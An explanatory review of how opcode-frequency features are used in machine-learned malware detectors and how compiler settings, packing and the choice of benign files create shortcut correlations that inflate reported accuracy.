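# Opcode frequency differences as shortcuts in learned malware detectors

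## Opcode counts and how a detector learns from them

Malware detection is the task of deciding whether a program is malicious or benign. Antivirus products have long done this mainly with signatures, short byte patterns that analysts take from known malware. A signature matches little beyond the malware it came from, and the number of new programs is enormous. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites a finding that 94% of the applications on a sample of 100 million machines were unique to one machine. Detectors that learn from examples are attractive because they can judge a file that nobody has seen before. Many of these detectors look at the machine instructions inside a program, and the simplest thing to measure about instructions is how often each kind occurs. These frequencies often differ between malicious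 and benign programs, but they may differ for reasons unrelated to malice.

### From a program to a list of counts

A processor runs a program as a sequence of machine instructions. The opcode is the part of an instruction that names the operation, such as move, add or jump. The operands specify the registers, memory locations or numbers that the operation applies to. The program file stores these instructions as bytes, which a disassembler translates into readable form. A detector can then discard the operands and keep the opcodes.

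Two disassemblers can produce different opcode counts for the same file because they may find instructions in different ways. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025) describes two approaches. Linear sweep decodes a region of the file from beginning to end, including any data among the instructions. Recursive descent starts at the program's entry point and follows its jumps and calls. This avoids the data but can miss code that the program reaches only through an address computed at run time. *SoK* (2020), a survey of disassemblers for Intel-type processors, similarly finds that strict recursive descent yields correct instructions but often too few of them, while linear sweep recovers the most instructions but makes errors when data is embedded in the code.

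An opcode histogram is the count or share of each opcode in a program, ignoring order. For example, the fragment move, add, move, jump has a histogram of two moves, one add and one jump, or shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Reordering these instructions would change what the fragment does but not its histogram. An opcode n-gram is a run of n consecutive opcodes treated as one feature, so it keeps a little of the order. The fragment contains three n-grams of length two, which are move-add, add-move and move-jump. A detector can record how often each n-gram occurs or only whether it occurs. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* treats this as a choice between frequency and usage. The drawback of n-grams is their number, since 100 opcodes allow 10,000 different pairs and a million triples.

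A detector can also count n-grams of raw bytes, which requires no disassembly. Raff, Curtin and colleagues (2025) report in *Zipf-Gramming* that a classifier on byte n-grams is the only approach they have found fast enough for many production settings. Byte n-grams are different features from opcode n-grams, so results for one do not automatically hold for the other.

A detector reads static features from the file without running it, and records dynamic features while the program runs. The two can give very different opcode counts, since an instruction inside a loop that repeats a million times counts once in a static histogram and a million times in a dynamic one. Raff and Nicholas point out that a running program may not reach all of its code, and that static disassembly may not find instructions the program's author has hidden. Malware can also detect that it is running in an analyst's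 virtual machine and behave differently there.

Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that its original code appears only when it runs, widens the gap between static and dynamic opcode counts. A static histogram of a packed file mainly describes the unpacking routine, along with whatever instructions the disassembler produces from the compressed or encrypted data. In *A Comparison of Static, Dynamic, and Hybrid Analysis for Malware Detection*, Damodaran, Di Troia and colleagues (2022) trained hidden Markov models (statistical models of sequences) on opcode sequences and Windows function calls, each extracted both statically and dynamically. As one might expect, the dynamic features generally did better. But the benign set consisted of 40 programs that come with Windows, such as Notepad and the calculator, so it is hard to know how far the ranking applies to other software.

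### Learned detectors and shortcuts

A learned detector is a function with adjustable parameters that maps a program's features, here its opcode counts, to a verdict. Its developers gather programs, label each one malicious or benign, and run a training procedure that adjusts the parameters to make the verdicts match the labels as closely as possible. The procedure receives only the counts and labels, with no definition of malicious behavior, so the detector can learn to rely on any difference in the counts that separates the two labels.

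Rathore, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Malware Detection using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, counted how often each of 1,600 opcodes appeared in 11,308 malicious and 2,819 benign Windows programs, then trained several models on the counts. The best was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, with 99.78% accuracy. The deep neural networks did somewhat worse. Researchers have continued to use opcode features. *JDroid*, which presents a more recent opcode-based detector for Android, lists a series of predecessors with reported scores mostly of 95% or more.

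A figure like 99.78% doesn't show whether the forest learned something about malicious behaviour or found a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not depend on whether a program is malicious. The term comes from machine learning more broadly. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, apply it to the decision rule rather than the cue, and define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more formal account. It calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the task as its designers intend it, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. This definition does not depend on the strength of the correlation,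 so a spurious correlation can be perfect.

### Where a difference in frequency comes from

Malicious and benign files can differ in opcode frequency because of what the programs do, how they were built or packed, or how researchers collected the files.

Cryptocurrency mining clearly shows how a program's behaviour can affect its opcode counts. A miner repeatedly computes hash functions, which consist largely of bitwise operations such as exclusive or (XOR) and rotation. In *An Application Agnostic Defense Against the Dark Arts of Cryptojacking*, Lachtar, Abu Elkhail and colleagues disassembled a core hash function from software for the currency Monero. Moves made up an unremarkable 56% of its instructions, but XOR made up 24%. These are shares of the static code, so they don't reflect how often the function loops. In *SEISMIC*, Wang, Ferrell and colleagues (2018) counted instructions as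 they ran, in programs written in WebAssembly, a bytecode that web browsers execute. They tracked five instructions, chosen for their link to mining, and calculated each one's share of the total for those five. XOR's share was 22.6% in the CoinHive miner, against roughly 0.3% to 2.5% in seven games and graphics programs. Its share in two other miners was 6.9% and 3.6%, much closer to the games, and at least one of those miners uses a different mining algorithm.

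A miner that runs with the user's consent executes the same instructions as one that runs covertly. The share of XOR instructions can therefore help a detector find mining, but it can't show whether the user consented, which is what matters for finding abuse. Wang and colleagues designed their tool with this in mind, so it warns the user that a script is mining and lets the user decide.

Two programs that behave identically can have different opcode counts because they were built differently. Compilers vary in the instructions they choose, and Raff and Nicholas list newer compilers and changes in which libraries are popular among the reasons that the population of programs drifts over time. Packing replaces the visible code altogether. Malware authors pack programs to hide them, but commercial developers also do it to deter copying or shrink a download, so packing alone does not show that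 a program is malicious. It is still common enough in malware that a detector can benefit from recognising it, and Mohammed and Zhang (2026) note in *Beyond the Wrapper* that opcode n-grams capture patterns from packers and libraries. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) found that networks that take in whole files relied heavily on empty space left by the compiler, and correspondingly less on the compiled code. Their dataset was small and their models did not use opcode counts, so the finding shows that a detector can rely heavily on traces of the build but does not measure the effect for opcodes.

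The way files are collected is the least visible of these influences and perhaps the most common. Malware is easy to get, since it spreads by itself and volunteers share it. A representative sample of benign programs is harder to gather, and most researchers have used the files from a Microsoft Windows installation. Raff and Nicholas say that this problem affects almost all the papers in their survey, apart from those by companies with private data. A model trained on such files can classify everything that does not come from Microsoft as malware. Labelling also adds bias. An expert may need around ten hours to characterise one malicious file, so researchers rely on the combined verdicts of antivirus products and often drop the files on which the products disagree, leaving those that are easier to classify.

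In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) measured how data collection affects a detector that uses opcode sequences. They built two sets of Android apps, each containing the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets to one set and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They then trained a linear model on each set, using the opcode features of an earlier detector, Opseqs.

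| Measure | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.883 | 0.734 |

Recall, the share of malicious programs that a detector flags, fell by 15 percentage points when the malicious and benign programs came from the same store. Precision, the share of flagged programs that are malicious, fell by 11 points. Accuracy barely changed, but it is a poor measure on data like these, where a detector that flags nothing would score 0.909.

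The model had probably learned, in part, to tell the stores apart. Arp and colleagues could show this almost directly for a second model, built on other features, because the address of Google Play was one of its five strongest signs of a benign app. They report no such feature for the opcode model. Malware that gets into the official store may also be harder to recognise, which could explain some of the fall. The experiment is still a good reason to distrust a high score on files of mixed origin, and the catalogue of pitfalls it belongs to remains standard advice, for instance in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026).

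The remedy for a spurious correlation depends on whether the correlation exists in the world or only in the dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls these world-induced and sampling-induced correlations. A benign class made up of Windows files is an artefact of sampling, and better sampling removes it. If malware authors pack their programs more often than other developers do, even a perfectly representative dataset will contain that correlation, and a detector can still rely on it.

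### Why accuracy does not separate the sources

In the data of Rathore and colleagues, all these influences vary together. The malware came from servers that infected visitors through their browsers in 2012 and 2013. The benign files were the default contents of several versions of Windows. A typical benign file in this set is therefore a system utility, carries traces of Microsoft's build process, and comes from a Windows installation. If a rule that recognises harmless behaviour and a rule that recognises Microsoft's build give the same verdict on every file in the set, neither accuracy nor any other score computed from those verdicts can distinguish them.

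Holding some files back for testing does not help when they come from the same sources as the training files. Rathore and colleagues used cross-validation, in which each third of the data serves once as the test set, but every third draws on the same exploit servers and the same set of Windows files. They also generated synthetic benign examples to balance the classes. Their reported accuracy is exactly the average of the detection rates for the two classes, which suggests that the test data also included synthetic examples. That would make the test data even more similar to the training data.

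Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the general point with a toy problem in which they trained a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but performed poorly when the experimenters moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would all have worked on the original pictures, so only pictures that broke the arrangement could show which one the network was using. The equivalent test for a malware detector is a set of files in which behaviour, build and origin are no longer correlated.

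A model may rely on spurious features even when relevant ones are available. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, training tends to favour whichever feature is easier to learn, and to favour the spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier. Opcode histograms look vulnerable to both problems. They discard instruction order and all operands, which removes much of the information about behaviour, whereas a compiler's typical instruction choices can show up throughout a file.

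### A linear score and an invented example

The simplest learned detector computes a weighted sum of opcode shares:

score = (weight of A × share of A) + (weight of B × share of B) + …

A linear detector flags a program as malicious if its score, a weighted sum of its opcode counts, is above zero. During training, an opcode that is more common in the malicious files tends to get a positive weight, and one more common in the benign files a negative weight. The model that Arp and colleagues trained was linear. The weights of a linear model are easy to inspect, and *Word Embedding Techniques for Malware Evolution Detection* (2021) trains such models on opcode sequences and compares their weights to look for changes in malware families over time.

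In this invented example, a detector uses three opcodes, A, B and C, with weights of +2, 0 and −6. A program has 50 A instructions, 40 B instructions and 10 C instructions, so its score is 2 × 0.50 + 0 × 0.40 − 6 × 0.10 = 0.40, and the detector flags it. Now suppose that someone inserts ten instructions that leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

| Program | A | B | C | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
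| Original | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.40 | flagged |
| Ten more B | 50 | 50 | 10 | about 0.36 | flagged |
| Ten more C | 50 | 40 | 20 | about −0.18 | not flagged |

The ten B instructions lower the score even though B has a weight of zero. They lengthen the program to 110 instructions, which reduces the share of A from 0.50 to about 0.45 and the share of C from 0.10 to about 0.09. Adding any opcode dilutes the shares of the others in this way. The new score is an average of the old score and the added opcode's weight, in proportion to the number of instructions each represents. Adding B therefore pulls this detector's score slightly towards 0 but never below it, while adding C pulls it towards −6. Ten more A instructions would have raised the score to about 0.55. Only opcodes with negative weights, such as C, can move the score far towards a benign verdict.

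Many linear models include a constant term, which shifts the dividing line away from zero, so dilution alone can change how a program close to the line is classified. Other detectors, such as those of Rathore and colleagues, use raw counts, which are not diluted because adding B leaves the counts of A and C unchanged.

The weight of −6 records an association but not the reason for it. C may belong to a task that malware seldom performs, or the compiler that produced most of the benign files may use it often. In the second case, the detector makes mistakes even without an adversary, because a harmless program from a compiler that never emits C gets a positive score if it contains even one A.

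In a linear model like the one in the example, an opcode's weight fixes the direction in which an addition pulls the score. Nonlinear models, such as random forests and neural networks, lack this guarantee because the effect of one opcode can depend on the amounts of all the others. A decision tree might test whether the share of A exceeds 0.48. Adding the ten B instructions would then change the result of that test, and possibly the verdict, by diluting A, although the tree never tests B. A large amount of C might change nothing if the tree tests C only on a branch that this program does not reach. The same addition can also push the scores of two programs in opposite directions.

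## The 2006 comparison of opcode frequencies in malware and ordinary programs

Opcode counts can help a detector only if malicious and ordinary programs use opcodes at different rates. Daniel Bilar, then at Wellesley College, measured those rates in 67 malicious and 20 ordinary Windows programs. He presented the results at the Black Hat security conference as *Statistical Structures* (2006) and published them as *Opcodes as predictor for malware* (2007). His best-known finding, that rare opcodes explain 12–63% of the variation in frequency, is weaker than it sounds.

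### Sampling and counting

Bilar took his ordinary programs from one computer running Windows XP. He listed its 538 executable programs, grouped them by file size and drew 20 at random from across the groups. The malware came from a collection of 250 files belonging to his collaborator Chris Ries. Bilar sorted these files into seven classes and drew 67 from them at random. Two of the classes were kernel-mode rootkits, which hide other malware from within the core of the operating system, and user-mode rootkits, which hide it from the level of an ordinary program. The other five were hacking tools, bots, trojans, viruses and worms.

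He then disassembled every file and counted the opcodes. The ordinary programs contained about 1.52 million instructions and the malware about 665,000. The average ordinary program was nearly eight times as long as the average malicious one. The same five opcodes (move, push, call, pop and compare) were the most common in both groups, and 14 opcodes made up roughly 90% of all instructions.

Bilar tested those 14 common opcodes and, separately, 14 rare ones. The rare ones were chosen at random from the opcodes that each made up less than 0.2% of instructions, according to *Nuevo Enfoque para la Detección de Malware basado en Métodos de Recuperación* (Santos Grueiro, 2011), a doctoral thesis that builds on the study.

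### The chi-squared test and Cramér's V

For each malware class, the data form a table with one row per opcode and two columns, one for the ordinary programs and one for the class. Pearson's chi-squared test compares the count in each cell with the count one would expect if both columns used the opcodes in the same proportions:

expected count = row total × column total / N

χ² = sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected

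Here N is the total of the counts in the table. A large χ² means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, provided the observations are independent. To find which opcodes were responsible, Bilar also calculated a z-score for each one, which is the gap between the observed and expected counts divided by its standard error.

χ² depends on the amount of data. If every count in the table doubles, χ² doubles too, although the proportions are the same. With a million instructions, even a trivial difference will pass the test. Cramér's V, a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly two categorical variables are associated, corrects for this:

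V = √( χ² / (N × (k − 1)) )

where k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Bilar's tables have two columns, so k − 1 is 1 and V is simply √(χ²/N).

### Which opcodes differed

The table gives V for both sets of opcodes and the rates of two opcodes that differed a good deal. Bilar prints V as a percentage. A software interrupt is an instruction that transfers control to an operating system routine.

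| Programs | V, common opcodes | V, rare opcodes | Move, share of instructions | Software interrupts per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 25.3% | 25 |
| Kernel-mode rootkits | 0.10 | 0.63 | 37.0% | 4,028 |
| User-mode rootkits | 0.06 | 0.36 | 29.0% | 981 |
| Tools | 0.04 | 0.42 | 25.4% | 921 |
| Bots | 0.15 | 0.17 | 34.6% | 0 |
| Trojans | 0.10 | 0.16 | 30.5% | 0 |
| Viruses | 0.06 | 0.10 | 16.1% | 108 |
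| Worms | 0.05 | 0.12 | 22.2% | 0 |

Opcode frequencies varied by type of malware. Move instructions were more common in kernel-mode rootkits and bots than in ordinary programs, but much less common in viruses. Push was less common in bots (14.1%) and more common in viruses (22.7%) than in ordinary programs (19.5%). A detector that treats all malware as one class would average out some of these differences.

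Bilar judged common opcodes to be more frequent in malware than in ordinary programs in about a third of the comparisons, less frequent in a third and similar in a third. For rare opcodes, he judged one fifth of the comparisons to be higher, one tenth lower and seven tenths similar. Later papers often give the shares for rare opcodes as 70% similar, 30% higher and 10% lower, which add up to 110%. Santos Grueiro repeats these figures. *Control Flow Change in Assembly as a Classifier in Malware Analysis* (Linke and Le-Khac, 2016) also repeats them, but mistakenly applies them to the common opcodes. The sentence appears there in quotation marks, so the error may well come from the 2007 article. The figures in the slides are correct, since 17 of the 98 z-scores for rare opcodes are above 3, 11 are below −3 and 70 lie in between.

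### What "12–63% of frequency variation" means

The 12–63% range consists of the values of V for the rare opcodes, from 0.12 for worms to 0.63 for kernel-mode rootkits. It leaves out viruses, at 0.10. More importantly, the share of variation in a two-column table is V², not V, just as the variance explained by a correlation is the square of the correlation coefficient. Squaring reduces 12–63% to about 1–40%, and the 5–15% that Bilar reports for the common opcodes to less than 3%.

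If all the rare instructions from the ordinary programs and the kernel-mode rootkits are pooled, knowing which of the 14 opcodes an instruction is accounts for 40% of the variance in which group it came from. The 40% is not the share of programs that a detector would classify correctly. The 14 opcodes together make up only about 0.3% of the instructions in the ordinary programs. One of the viruses in the slides has 615 instructions, so at that rate it would contain about two rare ones, which gives a detector very little evidence.

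Most of the 0.63 comes from one opcode. The published rates imply that the kernel-mode rootkits contained about 22,000 instructions in total, of which 147 were among the 14 rare opcodes and 89 were software interrupts. The ordinary programs contained about 4,760 rare instructions, including 38 interrupts. The expected number of interrupts in the rootkits is therefore

127 × 147 / 4,907 ≈ 3.8

and this one cell contributes (89 − 3.8)² / 3.8, or about 1,910, to χ². The corresponding cell for the ordinary programs adds about 60. The whole table comes to roughly 2,060, which gives a V of 0.65, close to Bilar's figure. Without the interrupts, V would be about 0.14. The same opcode also supplies most of χ² for the user-mode rootkits and the tools, the two classes with the next highest values. "Rare opcodes are a better predictor" is thus largely a statement about software interrupts in three of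 the seven classes.

Some of the other findings rest on very small counts. Viruses have a z-score of 3.8 for an instruction that reads the processor's clock, but the rates imply that all the viruses together contained only two of these instructions. The chi-squared test is unreliable when expected counts are this small (a common rule of thumb is that they should be at least five).

### What 87 programs can show

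The χ² test treats more than two million instructions as independent observations. Instructions from the same program are not independent, because a programmer or compiler that favours an opcode will use it repeatedly. The real sample is closer to 87 programs, with fewer than ten per malware class on average. If two of the rootkits contained most of the 89 interrupts, χ² would be the same as if the interrupts were spread evenly across all the rootkits.

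In his slides, Bilar also compared the ordinary programs with each other by file size. For those between 100 kilobytes and 1 megabyte, the z-score was 24.2 for move and −22.6 for push, and nine of the 14 common opcodes had z-scores above 3 or below −3. The z-scores for user-mode rootkits were similar, at 20.6 for move and −21.0 for push. Bilar concluded that frequencies were roughly the same across file sizes, which seems a fair reading of the proportions. But z-scores this large cannot show that a difference is related to malice, since harmless programs from one computer produce them too.

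The choice of ordinary programs is a further problem. All 20 came from one machine, so they reflect what its owner had installed and which compilers the makers of that software used. They were also all stand-alone programs, whereas kernel-mode rootkits run inside the operating system. Harmless device drivers would be the natural comparison for those rootkits, but the sample had none. Bilar tentatively suggested that the rootkits' unusual profile came from hand-written assembly code. That is plausible, but writing assembly by hand is not malicious in itself, so a detector that relied on it would be using a shortcut.

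Bilar recorded each program's compiler where he could identify it, and any packer used on the malware, but did not separate the results by either. The choice of compiler alone can change opcode frequencies, and *Opcode statistics for detecting compiler* examines whether those frequencies can reveal how a program was built. Bilar's list of further work includes more samples, stricter control of false positives, and an analysis that takes compiler and file size into account.

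The malware and ordinary programs in the 2006 study differed in their opcode frequencies, slightly for common opcodes and more for a few rare ones. The study doesn't establish why they differed, or whether another 20 ordinary programs would have given the same result.

A March 2026 slide deck, *Malware opcode signal retrospective 2006-2026*, claims to update the comparison and puts V at 8–40% for current malware. It is weak evidence because it gives no dataset, sample sizes or calculation for that range. It also misreports the original comparison, giving a range of 30–35% for move when the figure for ordinary programs was 25.3%. An account named "dyb" posted the deck, but Bilar's authorship is unconfirmed, and the slides refer to him in the third person. The deck ends by recommending that researchers repeat the study on more than 100,000 samples.

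### From a comparison to a detector

Bilar proposed opcode frequencies as a quick way to identify malware but did not build a detector. Shabtai and colleagues (2012) built one using a far larger set of files in *Detecting unknown malicious code by applying classification techniques on OpCode patterns*. They started with 7,688 malicious files from VX Heaven, a public malware archive, and 22,735 benign files from Windows XP machines on their campus. Their disassembler could not handle many of the packed or compressed files, which left 5,677 malicious and 20,416 benign ones. This excluded about a quarter of the malware but only a tenth of the benign files, so the results describe malware that is easier to disassemble than usual.

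A later study used sequences of one to six opcodes (n-grams), where Bilar had used only single opcodes. The files contained 515 different opcodes, 39,011 pairs and 443,730 triples. For each length, the study kept the 1,000 n-grams that occurred in the most files, then narrowed these to between 50 and 300. It tried eight learning algorithms in 1,152 combinations of settings, each with five-fold cross-validation.

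Opcode pairs did best, though not by a significant margin. A random forest using the 300 most widespread pairs reached an accuracy of 95.1%, while a detector that flagged nothing would have reached 78%. The forest missed about one malicious file in six (a recall of 0.843) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the benign files.

Shabtai and colleagues also tested their detectors on later malware, which few of the early studies did. They sorted files created from 2000 to 2007 by year, trained on those up to a given year, and tested on each later year. Detectors with more recent training data did better. With yearly retraining, recall stayed above 0.95 and the false positive rate was around 10%. One file in ten was malicious in these tests, so out of 1,000 files the detector would correctly flag about 95 and wrongly flag about 90. Every algorithm was markedly less accurate on the files from 2007. The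 researchers suspected that new types of malware appeared that year, but they didn't test this, and a change in compilers or in the benign files could have had the same effect.

Santos, Brezo and colleagues (2013), in *Opcode sequences as representation of executables for data-mining-based unknown malware detection*, took up Bilar's idea that some opcodes are more informative than others. They gave each opcode a weight according to how much its frequency reveals about the class of a program. Santos Grueiro's thesis sets out the method in detail. The weight is the mutual information between the opcode's frequency X and the class Y:

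I(X; Y) = sum over x and y of p(x, y) × log( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) )

This is zero if the frequency is unrelated to the class, and grows as the two become more closely linked. The detector then multiplies each opcode sequence's share of a program by the weights of the opcodes in that sequence. Santos Grueiro calculated the weights from 13,189 malicious files from VX Heaven and 13,000 benign files from his group's own computers. Common opcodes such as move, push and add tended to get low weights, which agrees with Bilar's finding, and the sample was 300 times as large as Bilar's. But like the weights of a linear model, these weights show that an opcode is associated with the class, not why.

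Santos Grueiro tested the detector with ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files, after removing packed malware. The best result for single opcodes was 92.9% accuracy, with a recall of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 3%. The best result for opcode pairs was 95.9% accuracy, with a recall of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 2%. Combining single opcodes and pairs did not help. The plain histogram therefore gave most of the performance, and the limited order information in pairs added three percentage points of accuracy.

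These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. The test malware came from the same archive as the malware used for the weights, and 13,189 files were most of that archive, so many of the test files had probably already influenced the weights. He also seems to have selected the 1,000 most informative pairs before splitting the data, which would let the test files' labels affect the choice of features. The aim was to detect unknown malware, but he counted any file outside the training portion as unknown and did not train on older files and test on newer ones.

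Researchers still build detectors on opcode sequences. *FORENSICS*, for instance, is a framework that feeds opcode sequences of varying length to a neural network. In *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?*, Zak, Raff and Nicholas (2017) ran a harder test, checking whether such detectors still work on files from another source. They tested several kinds of instruction n-grams, including the kind that Shabtai and colleagues used. They trained on files from an antivirus company, then tested on separate files from the same company and on a second collection with benign files from Windows installations. The instruction n-grams overfitted severely and did not generalise beyond data similar to the training set. Zak and colleagues think that earlier studies may have got good results because they trained and tested on Microsoft's files.

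Disassemblers use one name for instructions that the processor encodes in different ways. The compare instruction, for example, can begin with any of nine byte values, depending on its operands. Bilar, Shabtai and Santos all counted instructions by name. Zak and colleagues partly remedied the failure by counting each encoding separately. Their detectors then generalised much better, so at least some of the failure came from information that counting by name loses.

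## How compilers and the choice of benign files change opcode counts

Keeping a program's source code fixed and changing only the compiler or its settings shows how much the build alone changes the opcode counts. Van Rijsbergen (2018) did this in *Opcode statistics for detecting compiler settings*, a student project at the University of Amsterdam. He wanted to recover how someone had built an old program. Because he kept the source code fixed and used no malware, any difference in the counts has to come from the build.

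### The same source code, built differently

Van Rijsbergen compiled 20 common Linux programs written mainly in C, including the bash shell, the text editor vim and the encryption software OpenSSL. He built one set with eight versions of GCC, a widely used free compiler, from 4.4 to 7.2. He built the other with a single version at six optimisation settings: none, three increasing levels, one for small files and one for maximum speed. The second set has only 17 programs because OpenSSL and two others would not compile with every setting. He pooled the opcodes of all the programs in each build and compared the 30 most common.

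The optimisation setting affected opcode counts much more than the compiler version did. Move made up about half of all instructions without optimisation and about a third with it. Unoptimised code typically keeps each variable in memory and copies it to and from a register whenever the program uses it, while optimised code keeps more variables in registers. The two highest optimisation levels and the maximum-speed setting also produced sharply different counts of two forms of the no-operation instruction than the other three settings did. Compilers use these instructions as padding to align code in memory, so even harmless programs contain them, in numbers that depend on the build. Between GCC versions, the biggest changes were in less dominant opcodes such as push and pop, which became more common from version 4.8.

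His summary table gives these values of Cramér's V, the measure of association that Bilar also used:

| Comparison | V, single opcodes | V, opcode pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GCC versions | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Six optimisation settings | 0.116 | 0.136 |

The project's text differs from the table in two places. It gives 0.026 for single opcodes across versions, a trivial difference, and 0.136 for single opcodes across settings, which the table lists as the value for pairs. The table is probably right, because the text also describes the value for pairs as slightly higher than the value for single opcodes.

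A further row of the table, with a V of 0.055, appears to compare the 20 programs with each other under one compiler. This gives a sense of scale, but the formula for V divides by k − 1, which is 19 for 20 programs, 7 for eight versions and 5 for six settings. Without that division, χ²/N is

programs: 19 × 0.055² ≈ 0.057

settings: 5 × 0.116² ≈ 0.067

versions: 7 × 0.025² ≈ 0.004

By this rough measure, changing the optimisation setting altered the opcode counts about as much as switching to a different program. The comparison is rough partly because five programs supply 79% of the opcodes, so the pooled figures mostly describe those five, as van Rijsbergen acknowledges. The pooled figures also don't show whether every program responds to a setting in the same way, which he leaves to later work.

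It is tempting to set the 0.116 beside Bilar's 0.04–0.15 for common opcodes and conclude that compiler settings matter about as much as malice. The numbers don't allow that. Bilar's tables have two columns, while van Rijsbergen's have six or eight. Five of his six settings involve optimisation and share a similar proportion of moves, which dilutes the contrast with the sixth. In a table with equal amounts of unoptimised and optimised code, the move instruction alone would give

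V = (0.50 − 0.33) / (2 × √(0.415 × 0.585)) ≈ 0.17

V also shrinks when one column is much smaller than the other, as it was for Bilar's malware classes, and the two studies used different opcodes and operating systems. The raw shares are a little easier to compare. Optimisation changed the share of moves by about 17 percentage points, and the largest gap between any of Bilar's malware classes and his ordinary programs was 12 points.

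### From a build difference to a shortcut

Suppose, as an invented example, that all the benign files in a training set come from companies that optimise their code, and all the malware comes from people who don't. A detector could then do well by labelling a program malicious if moves make up more than 42% of its instructions. But it would flag a student's harmless, unoptimised program and miss optimised malware. Real programs vary around the averages, so this rule would not separate the classes perfectly, but a detector can combine many weak cues of this kind.

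This requires being able to tell from a single program how it was built, which van Rijsbergen did not test. He describes an earlier experiment in which Austin and colleagues modelled the opcode sequences of 92 programs from four compilers. Their accuracy was poor at first but exceeded 90% once they kept only the most common opcodes. *Source-Free Detection and Impact Analysis of Compiler Optimization Problems in Mobile Applications* (2026) presents a classifier that identified which of five optimisation levels was used for 93.0% of compiled libraries, provided each library used one level throughout. Unoptimised code was the easiest to recognise. So a detector can learn build settings, at least when the differences are large.

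Library code can also create shortcuts, because many programs contain copies of the same standard functions, and the compiled form of a function depends on the compiler version and settings. Karbab (2026) points out in *AsmRAG* that a detector might flag a harmless program because it shares a particular compiled version of a printing function with a malware family. Filters that remove known library code by exact matching don't reliably prevent this, since the code no longer matches after a small compiler change.

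Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications*, tested how inlining, a compiler optimisation, affects six malware detectors. Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This removes call instructions, duplicates others and makes further optimisations possible. The detectors used 62 features, including counts of different kinds of instruction and measures of how the program's parts connect, so they relied on more than an opcode histogram. The 761 malware files came from VirusShare, a public collection, and belonged to three families that infect internet-connected devices. The benign files were open-source programs that the researchers compiled themselves.

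The detectors' average accuracy was 0.98 on malware as found in the wild. When the researchers substituted 200 malicious programs that they had recompiled from leaked source code with unusually heavy inlining, average accuracy fell to 0.77 and average recall fell from 0.98 to 0.79. Both versions served the same purpose because they came from the same source code, so the detectors must have relied partly on how the programs were built.

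Inlining may not have caused the whole fall. In the original data, the researchers had built the benign programs and unknown people had built the malware, so the label was already associated with the toolchain (the compiler and its accompanying tools and libraries). The recompiled malware therefore differed from the original malware in toolchain as well as in inlining. Testing malware recompiled at ordinary settings would have distinguished the two effects, but Abusabha and colleagues report no separate result for it.

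Abusabha and colleagues also applied an attribution method, which scores how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. In every model trained on the original data, the dominant feature was the number of instructions that the analysis tool could not categorise. They traced its influence to an instruction for filling a block of memory, which was frequent in the malware. Harmless programs fill memory too, and compilers often generate such instructions themselves, so the feature seems to reflect how a program was built more than whether it is malicious.

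Adding heavily inlined programs to the training data raised the two neural networks' average accuracy on the inlined test set from 0.73 to 0.83, but their recall fell from 0.72 to 0.65. The networks missed more malware than before, so the accuracy gain came entirely from fewer false alarms.

### Detectors that recognise Microsoft

Researchers can introduce a build difference without thinking about compilers, just by taking their benign files from Windows. In *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016) noticed the problem when detectors trained on such files scored well in cross-validation but badly on new data, so they sought a second, more representative collection from an antivirus company.

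Group A, their original collection, followed the usual practice. Its training set had 175,875 malicious files from VirusShare and 269,431 benign files, nearly all from Windows installations. The researchers tested on other VirusShare files and on the files of Windows 8, which they had kept out of training. Group B, the company's collection, was meant to represent the programs found on real desktop computers, excluding Microsoft's own. It had 200,000 malicious and 200,000 benign files for training and another 77,349 for testing. A third collection, Open Malware, contained only malicious files.

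The detector was a linear model on byte 6-grams. The researchers started with the 200,000 most widespread 6-grams and used a training method that sets the weights of uninformative ones to zero. Accuracy in this table weights the malicious and benign classes equally, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test files | Trained on Group A | Trained on Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (accuracy) | 99.6% | 87.0% |
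| Group B (accuracy) | 68.1% | 92.5% |
| Open Malware (recall) | 97.2% | 81.2% |

The model trained on Group A was almost perfect on data of the same kind but poor on the company's data. Raff and colleagues think it had learned to treat everything from outside Microsoft as malware. Such a model would flag nearly all the files in Open Malware, so high recall there doesn't show that it can detect malware. The strongest evidence comes from the few benign training files from outside Microsoft. The model wrongly flagged 43% of the programs from a freeware site and 39% of those from two sets of Unix-style tools for Windows, although it was trained on these files with benign labels. They made up less than half a percent of the benign class, so misclassifying them would barely lower its overall score.

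When Raff and colleagues forced the model to use as few 6-grams as possible, it selected fragments of the text "Microsoft Corporation", which appears in most Windows system files. About ten 6-grams were enough for 91% accuracy in cross-validation. Holding out Windows 8 files for testing was a sensible precaution, but it could not expose this shortcut because those files also contain the company's name.

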